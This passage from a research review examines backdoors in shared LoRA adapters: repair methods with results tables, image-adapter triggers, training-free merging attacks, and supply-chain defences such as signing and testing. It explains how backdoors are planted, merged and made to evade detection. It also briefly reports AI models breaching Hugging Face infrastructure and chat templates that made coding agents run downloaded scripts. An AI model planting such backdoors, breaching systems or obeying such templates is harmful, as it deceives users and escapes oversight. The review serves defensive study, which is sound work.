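2. Compute the refusal direction in each of the last eight layers for both versions, and scale each direction to length 1. Call the base model's direction b and the adapted model's direction c.
3. Remove from c the part that lies along b, and scale what remains to length 1. Call the result o.
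4. Whenever the adapter runs, add 1.1b + 0.6o to the internal state at each of those layers.

For example, let b = (1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the part of c along b, (0.6, 0), leaves (0, 0.8), so o = (0, 1). The patch adds (1.1, 0.6). It adds the same numbers to every input, with or without a trigger, so it pushes the model towards refusal in general. The strength has to be large enough to restore refusals of harmful requests but small enough not to disturb ordinary answers.

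Huo and colleagues trained adapters on school mathematics problems and on commonsense questions, with five backdoors that make the model answer harmful requests. The triggers ranged from a fixed word to combinations of several cues. The table gives averages over the five backdoors.

| Base model and task | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Task accuracy before (%) | Task accuracy after (%) |
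|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, mathematics | 76.8 | 39.0 | 72.3 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 73.7 | 40.2 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 78.2 | 50.1 | 59.7 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3, commonsense | 73.5 | 42.0 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.1, commonsense | 75.4 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, commonsense | 78.6 | 71.1 | 80.2 | 79.9 |

On mathematics, the patch removed between a third and a half of the successful attacks and lowered accuracy by about two points. The largest drop was eight points, for one backdoor on Llama 3. On commonsense questions, the patch didn't lower accuracy but was less effective, especially on Mistral. Fine-tuning on clean data, pruning, and a training method called CROW all did far worse than the patch on the mathematics adapters. Each changed the average attack success by less than four points, sometimes increasing it. Building a patch took about 15 seconds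 on Llama 3, compared with 20 to 83 seconds for the alternatives.

Using general instructions instead of mathematics problems as the harmless prompts lowered average attack success on Llama 3 from 39% to about 23% and slightly raised accuracy. The figures in the table may therefore understate how well the method works.

Applying the patch to other layers broke the model, and the scores show that attack success can be misleading on its own. Patching the early layers reduced task accuracy to zero and raised attack success to 100%, probably because the scoring counted nonsense as a successful jailbreak. Patching the middle layers gave zero for both, which would happen if the model refused everything.

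The patch is also limited because it works by strengthening refusals, and all five backdoors suppress refusals. It has no obvious way to stop an adapter from insulting users or recommending a particular medicine, and it could worsen a backdoor that makes a model refuse ordinary requests. The main results also omit how often a clean adapter answers the same triggered requests. This matters most for Mistral, since an unmodified Mistral model answered 83% of such requests in *BackdoorLLM*. Some of Mistral's apparent repair may therefore be refusals that the base model never had.

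An attacker who trains an adapter with the patch in mind can weaken the patch's effect. When Huo and colleagues tested this on Llama 3, the patch lowered average attack success only from 79% to 62%. The patch leaves the adapter file unchanged, so a user who shares the file without the patch also shares the full backdoor.

### Why a small update struggles to erase a backdoor

Fine-tuning an adapter on clean data is the most familiar repair, but it fails against these backdoors. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) explain a related failure, in which the backdoor is in the base model and the user trains a clean LoRA adapter on top of it. They argue that the backdoor survives mainly because the adapter's update is too weak and points partly in the wrong directions, whereas the usual explanation is that a low-rank update is too simple to overwrite it.

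By spectral strength they mean the largest singular value of a matrix, which is the most it can stretch any input. Write σ_pre for that of the poisoned base weights and σ_Δ for that of the adapter's update. For a simple linear classifier, they derive how far the update must be scaled up before the correct label beats the attacker's on a triggered input:

s* = ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_pre / σ_Δ.

Here ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor's push towards the attacker's label, ρ_cl is the strength of the update's push towards the correct one, and ρ_tr limits how much the trigger can change the update's push. Suppose σ_pre is 10, σ_Δ is 0.5, ρ_bd is 0.4, ρ_cl is 0.5 and ρ_tr is 0.1. Then s* = 1 × 20 = 20, so the update must be 20 times stronger. If better training raised ρ_cl to 0.9, a factor of 10 would be enough. (The published assumption sets only a minimum for the backdoor's push. The guarantee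 holds only if ρ_bd is the actual push or an upper limit on it.)

The paper that introduces the RoRA method reports that the largest singular values of ordinary LoRA updates were far below those of the base weights. Scaling up a finished LoRA update suppressed the backdoor only at very large factors, which also reduced accuracy. RoRA randomly drops some base weights during training so that the update has to learn more of the task itself. It also discourages the update from using the base model's main directions. After training, it scales the update until its largest singular value matches that of the base weights.

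On film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, Luong and Chen report the following attack success rates after training on clean data.

| Model | Ordinary LoRA (%) | Training all weights (%) | RoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.7 | 77.6 | 7.5 |
| RoBERTa | 99.7 | 13.8 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA | 100 | 33.7 | 2.3 |

Accuracy with RoRA stayed within about two points of ordinary LoRA. RoRA was much less effective when the trigger was a whole sentence and the task was to judge whether text is grammatical. Attack success in that case remained at 60% on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa.

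These experiments used classifiers with a poisoned base model, so they don't show that RoRA would repair a poisoned adapter. They are most relevant to someone who receives a model with a poisoned adapter already merged in, since the backdoor is then part of the base weights. Training a small clean adapter on top of such a model could easily leave the backdoor working.

### Repairs on merged adapters

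Huo and colleagues trained all the infected adapters in their LoRA-Patch tests on poisoned data. The defensive adapter's starting rate of 92.5% matches that of the directly trained maths adapter from 2024, while the merged adapter's rate was 90%. Luong and Chen poisoned full models. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing a repair on merged adapters when they added a safety adapter in *LoRATK*, but the attack remained mostly successful.

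Merged adapters may be easier to repair in some cases. If an attacker adds a feed-forward backdoor to a task adapter that changes only attention matrices, deleting the feed-forward part restores the original task adapter exactly. A defender could delete that part from any suspect adapter and rerun the task benchmark. If the score holds, the user loses little on that task by leaving the part out. Merging by stacking places the backdoor's rows and columns beside the task's, so removing the correct block also undoes the merge.

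These repairs would not work on every merge. If the task also depends on the feed-forward part, deleting that part damages the skill. If the attacker has compressed the merged update to a lower rank, the two adapters no longer occupy separate blocks. *LoRATK* used deletions only to locate a trained backdoor. Testing the same deletion as a repair would also require measuring how much of the task performance survives.

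## What this means for trusting third-party adapters

Users can delete a backdoored adapter, but they would rather identify it before installing it. Whether they can depends on who handled the file and what those people provided for others to check.

### From the author to the deployer

An author trains an adapter and uploads it to a hub such as Hugging Face. Other people may copy it to their own accounts, or merge it with other adapters and publish the result. A deployer then attaches one of these files to a base model and runs it. Any of these people can change how the adapter behaves.

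| Party | What they can change | What the next person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Training data, weights, settings and description | The weights, the behaviour and any signature |
| Hub | Any stored file | Whether the files match the author's signature |
| Re-uploader | Everything, including the name | Whether the files match the original |
| Merger | The choice of adapters, their strengths and the merging method | Whether repeating the merge gives the same weights |
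| Deployer | The base model, its precision, the prompt template and the connected tools | The behaviour of the finished system |

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle writes that an ordinary user can confirm that the base model is genuine by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. The user can also read the adapter's weights and test its behaviour, but cannot independently check its training data, its training procedure or its author's identity.

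Attackers could also target the hub itself. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's production infrastructure in July 2026 by exploiting the way it processes datasets. The article doesn't mention any altered models, but an intruder with write access to stored files could replace an adapter without its author noticing.

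### What training-free merging changes

To poison an adapter's training data, an attacker has to be its author or get hold of suitable data. Merging removes that requirement, so anyone who can download an adapter can publish an infected copy. The original author's honesty doesn't protect someone who installs that copy.

Merging also makes infected adapters easier to produce, because an attacker can merge the same backdoor-only adapter into many task adapters. Some merges may fail, as most feed-forward-only merges did on Qwen, but testing a merge takes less compute than training a new backdoor for each adapter.

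An infected copy can look like the original or even better. In one experiment with CBA, which keeps the target's structure, Chen and colleagues wrote the instructions for generating training inputs by hand, and the tampered safety judge scored 0.962 on its advertised task, compared with 0.931 for the original. The tampered masking adapter scored 0.974, compared with 0.957. A re-uploader could truthfully advertise these as improvements. (CBA isn't training-free, but it exploits the same point in the chain.)

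Few adapter authors release their training data, so attackers benefit from not needing it. Chen and colleagues examined 311 LoRA adapters and classed 221 as fully private, 55 as semi-public and 35 as fully public. Semi-public adapters use modified public datasets, but their authors haven't released the code used to modify them. Outsiders can't obtain the exact training data for the private and semi-public adapters, which together make up the paper's figure of about 89%. The paper's introduction describes this group more loosely, including adapters trained directly on public datasets, which doesn't match the breakdown.

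### How many adapters people share

In May 2025, Liu and colleagues counted the adapters on Hugging Face for four popular base models and read their configuration files to see which were LoRAs.

| Base model | Shared adapters | LoRA adapters | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,909 | 1,836 | 96.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 936 | 896 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 850 | 783 | 92.1 |
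| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 848 | 796 | 93.9 |

A search for "LoRA" on the site returned more than 36,000 results. A year later, Lelle said public hubs had hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, but gave no source.

The number of models on the hub probably grew by more than half in 13 months. Jiang (2025) reports over 2 million in October 2025, and *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026. Neither figure separates adapters from full models.

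These are counts of what people upload. They don't show how many people run a stranger's adapter, or for how long.

### The same problem in image models

*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the LoRA adapters people share for image generators can carry backdoors too. Its method, MasqLoRA, hides a backdoor in an adapter that draws a certain object or imitates an art style. For objects, the trigger is a common adjective in front of the object's name. For example, an adapter for cars draws cars as expected, but draws a cat when the adjective comes before "car".

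Ordinary training on poisoned examples mostly failed to produce this behaviour. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, a popular image generator, it succeeded only 5.4% of the time. Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to the similarity between prompts with and without the adjective, which means that training pushes a low-rank adapter towards conflicting outputs for almost the same input.

MasqLoRA therefore also trains the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns a prompt into numbers. Write s_p for the cosine similarity between the trigger phrase and the attacker's target, and s_n for its similarity to the original object. Training reduces

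(1 − s_p)² + (1 + s_n)².

If s_p is 0.2 and s_n is 0.9, the expression equals 0.64 + 3.61 = 4.25. If training swaps the two similarities, the expression falls to 0.01 + 1.44 = 1.45, and the trigger phrase comes to mean roughly what the target's name means.

With this addition, attack success rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL. The test used 5,000 triggered images for each of three targets. Ordinary prompts still produced suitable pictures, with a text-to-image match score of 31.4, compared with 32.4 for a clean adapter. But the five reported measures don't include a false trigger rate, so it's unclear how often other adjectives would also produce the cat.

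Users of image generators often load several adapters together. When Lyu and colleagues combined four of their infected object adapters, attack success was still 91.6%, though the text-to-image match fell from 31.2 to 27.3. For style adapters, success fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. Since all four adapters were infected, the test doesn't show how well one backdoor would work alongside benign adapters.

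MasqLoRA needs training, so it is evidence about sharing image adapters rather than about training-free attacks. The same comparison includes EvilEdit, which edits the image model's own weights and reached 98.3%. Victims of EvilEdit must download a complete altered model, which is harder to spread than an adapter.

### Safe file formats and malware scans

Some file formats for model weights, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and a description of how they are arranged.

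Hubs also look for hostile code. Hugging Face scans every file each time someone uploads a new version, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. A file with no result may still be in the queue, or the scan may have failed. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog describes a second tool, which analyses any code it finds inside a model file, since such code isn't always malicious. Hugging Face's page on Protect AI describes a third, which checks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats.

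A clean scan means the scanner recognised no hostile code. It is no evidence against a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored adapter's matrices contain ordinary numbers.

A safe weights file doesn't make the rest of the repository safe either. In July 2026, the security firm Zafran disclosed three serious flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a specially built repository could run code during loading despite a setting meant to prevent it. In one case, the library checked a configuration file and then fetched it again, which gave an attacker about 0.3 seconds to change the file between the check and the second fetch. Hugging Face had fixed the flaws in a version released on 1 May.

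### Hashes and signatures

Changing a single number in an adapter changes its hash. If the author publishes the hash somewhere an attacker can't alter it, a user can tell whether a copy is exact. A digital signature also identifies the signer. The signer creates it with a private key, and others can check it with the matching public key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format for models. The signature covers a list of all the files in a bundle and their hashes. This matters for adapters because their behaviour depends on more than the weights. If a signature covered only the weights file, a re-uploader could change α in the configuration from 16 to 64 and make the update four times as strong without invalidating the signature.

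*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, advises model authors to sign as early as possible and users to verify both after downloading and just before loading. The second check also catches changes made on the user's disk. The diffusers flaw shows why the check has to apply to the exact copy that the software loads.

A valid signature shows that an adapter's files haven't changed since someone signed them with a particular key, but not that they were harmless to begin with, because an attacker can sign a backdoored adapter too. CoSAI likewise cautions that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

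In PoisonGPT, researchers used the ROME edit to put a false fact into an open model, then uploaded the model under a name resembling the real publisher's. Google (2023) argues that signatures would expose attacks like this, because the tampered model would either fail verification or be traced to the attacker. Signatures would help a user who knows which signer to expect. But someone fooled by the similar name could successfully verify the impostor's signature, and it might be traced only to a throwaway account.

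So far, mostly large publishers have adopted the model-signing format. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. Neither example helps much with adapters from individual users, who may have no established identity to link to a key.

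### Provenance records and repeatable merges

A provenance record lists what went into a model and how it was made. Google recommends adding this information to a signature using SLSA, a specification for describing how software was built. CoSAI wants everyone who changes a model to sign the new version and extend its history, so a merged adapter would come with a record of both its components.

A signature on the record shows who made the claim but not whether it is true. An author can list a clean dataset and leave out the poisoned examples. CoSAI expects users who discover a false claim to stop trusting its author, which would deter an established company much more than an anonymous uploader.

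Records of training-free merges are easier to verify because anyone can repeat the calculation. If the record identifies both adapters by hash and gives their strengths and the merging method, the user can redo the merge and compare the results. The two results should match apart from small rounding differences, and an undeclared third adapter would cause a larger difference.

A user can check a suspicious copy in a similar way, by computing ΔW for both the original and the copy and subtracting the original's from the copy's. If the original's update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the copy's has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the difference has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). If the attacker added a backdoor-only adapter by stacking at full strength, this difference is exactly the backdoor's update. The user should compare the products BA rather than the separate matrices, since different pairs of B and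 A can have the same product.

A difference between a re-uploaded adapter and the original isn't proof of a backdoor, because the re-uploader might have trained the adapter further for honest reasons. Comparing them also requires the original, which users may not be able to find if the attacker renamed the copy or never published the task adapter.

### Reproducible training

If an author publishes the data, code and settings, someone else can retrain the adapter and compare the result with the published weights. An exact match would be strong evidence that the published data and procedure produced those weights. If the author had secretly trained on extra examples or merged in another adapter afterwards, the weights would not match.

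An exact match is difficult to get because training starts from random numbers, processes the data in random order, and may give slightly different results on different hardware. An approximate match is much weaker evidence, because small differences can hide poisoning.

Even an exact match can't show that the data are harmless. In one of Lelle's experiments, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones produced a backdoor that worked on every triggered test input. The adapter's accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7%, the same as without the poisoned examples. Anyone who repeated that training would get the backdoor too, so somebody still has to inspect the data.

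For most shared adapters, users can't even try this, because the exact training data aren't public.

### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test shows how an adapter behaved on the inputs tested. Authors can sign a test score to stop others from altering it, but a good score on the advertised task is weak evidence against a backdoor. Deployers learn more by testing the finished system on the kinds of requests they handle, including ones unrelated to the adapter's advertised task.

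Lyu and colleagues suggest testing image adapters for likely triggers. The tester takes pairs of phrases, such as an object's name with and without a common adjective, and measures how similar they are in the base model before and after attaching the adapter. A clean adapter changed the similarity only slightly, whereas the backdoored one reduced it sharply for the trigger. The test works only if it includes the right adjective, and an attacker who knew about it could choose a more unusual phrase.

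Li and colleagues found in their survey that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. A hub that screens only for signs of poisoned training may therefore miss a backdoor that an attacker added by merging or editing.

### What has happened on public hubs

The well-documented attacks on hub users have relied on hostile code, not backdoors in weights. The largest by reported downloads imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that copied the real model's description almost word for word and told users to run a script. The script installed software that steals passwords and other data. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within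 18 hours. The attackers may have inflated both numbers, so the number of victims is uncertain.

Antipov (October 2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the firm Pluto Security had found large numbers of fake models on Hugging Face. One of the most popular contained no neural network.

Düzgün's November scan found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. They were full models in the GGUF format, which people use to run models on their own computers. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains how they worked. Two had a remote-control program for Windows attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. On 26 November, their publisher changed the chat template, a short script that formats each prompt, so that the models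 began their replies with a command to unpack and start the program. The other three used the template to make AI coding agents download and run a script when the user began a question in a common way.

Those three models nearly fit the definition of a backdoor, because a cue in the input activates hidden behaviour. But the behaviour was in a readable template, so a user could find it by opening the file in suitable software. The attackers hid nothing in the weights of any of the five models, so the scan does not estimate how common backdoored adapters are.

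Some suspicious uploads come from researchers. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face and thought other security researchers might have uploaded some of them. About a fifth could open a connection that lets an outsider control the user's computer, which is dangerous whatever the uploader's intention. PoisonGPT was a research demonstration that planted a false fact without a trigger.

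There is no widely reported case of a backdoored LoRA adapter harming users outside research. This is only weak evidence that no such harm has occurred, because a slanted answer may look like an ordinary mistake by the model, whereas malware often leaves files and network connections that investigators can trace.

### How urgent the threat is

Liu and colleagues call their attack one of the most practically threatening backdoor attacks on language models, partly because nobody oversees an adapter on a private computer. To illustrate, they cite the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a character on a hosted role-playing service. The case involved no backdoor. The company was able to add safeguards afterwards, but nobody could do that for adapters already on users' machines.

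*Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) argues more broadly that attackers have already exploited some of the risks in sharing models. Security companies have also begun to work on adapters specifically. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so its interest shows that it expects demand but isn't evidence of attacks.

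The strongest reason to doubt that attackers will use these backdoors is that they have easier options. Suppose 1,000 people download a backdoored adapter, 50 keep using it, and each sends it 2,000 requests. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor works 90% of the time, it activates nine times, and the attacker may never learn of it. Malicious code, by contrast, can run on every computer that loads the file and send stolen passwords directly to the attacker.

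The number of downloads is also an assumption. Liu and colleagues reduce the attacker's goal to producing many infected adapters that still work well. They consider it reasonable to expect downloads because users are accustomed to trying shared files. Lyu and colleagues write that a single popular image adapter can attract hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads, but an unknown copy may attract almost none. Experiments that tie a backdoor to an ordinary phrase show that the phrase can work as a trigger, but they don't show that users will type it.

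The comparison with malware is less reassuring when the attacker can supply the trigger. Lelle's example is a developer who downloads an adapter to protect an application from malicious prompts. Anyone who knows the trigger could get past the protection, and the attacker needs only one valuable victim. A backdoor in an adapter that controls tools could also do serious damage after a single activation. Precautions make sense for such uses even before anyone documents a real case. The case for urgency is much weaker for someone using a stranger's adapter to write stories on a computer with no connected tools.

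Hubs could search for adapters whose weights nearly match those of an adapter from another account, and count distinct users instead of raw downloads. That would show how often people re-upload adapters with changes, and how many users choose the altered copy over the original.

### Practical controls

The controls below are in order of how much they establish about hidden behaviour, from the most to the least.

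1. **Training an adapter in-house on inspected data.** This removes the unknown author, re-uploader and merger. It still relies on the base model and on the inspection of the data.
2. **Getting the original adapters from their authors and repeating any merge.** A match rules out undeclared ingredients, but the originals may have backdoors of their own.
3. **Checking a signature over all the files against a known author.** This rules out changes after signing. The deployer should also fix the exact version in use, since the publisher of the two GGUF models added the activating template later.
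4. **Testing the complete system.** The tests should cover realistic requests, near-misses for likely triggers and harmful requests, with the clean base model as a comparison. A pass applies only to inputs like the ones tested.
5. **Scanning the weights.** A high score is a reason for more testing, and a low score is weak evidence of safety against an unfamiliar attack.
6. **Using safe formats and malware scans, and refusing custom code.** These establish nothing about the weights, but they are cheap and address the attacks that users actually face, so they should come first in practice.

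Download counts and trending positions don't belong on the list, because attackers can fake them.

Deployers should repeat the tests after every merge, even if each adapter passed separately. A merge creates new weights that the earlier signatures don't cover, and adapters that look harmless separately can be harmful together. Deployers should also retest after changing the merge strengths, the base model or its precision. Ten approved adapters allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, even before varying the merge strengths, so testing them all in advance is impractical and it's better to test the combinations that will run. Some serving software, including vLLM, lets users switch adapters while the model is running. Deployers who use this feature need to control which combinations it can load and record which adapters handled each request, so they can trace a bad answer.

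People who use third-party adapters can also limit the damage from a backdoor that passes every check. An adapter that summarises email doesn't need permission to send messages, and a person can approve any command before it runs. A downloaded safety judge shouldn't be the only filter between public requests and a system that can act on them.
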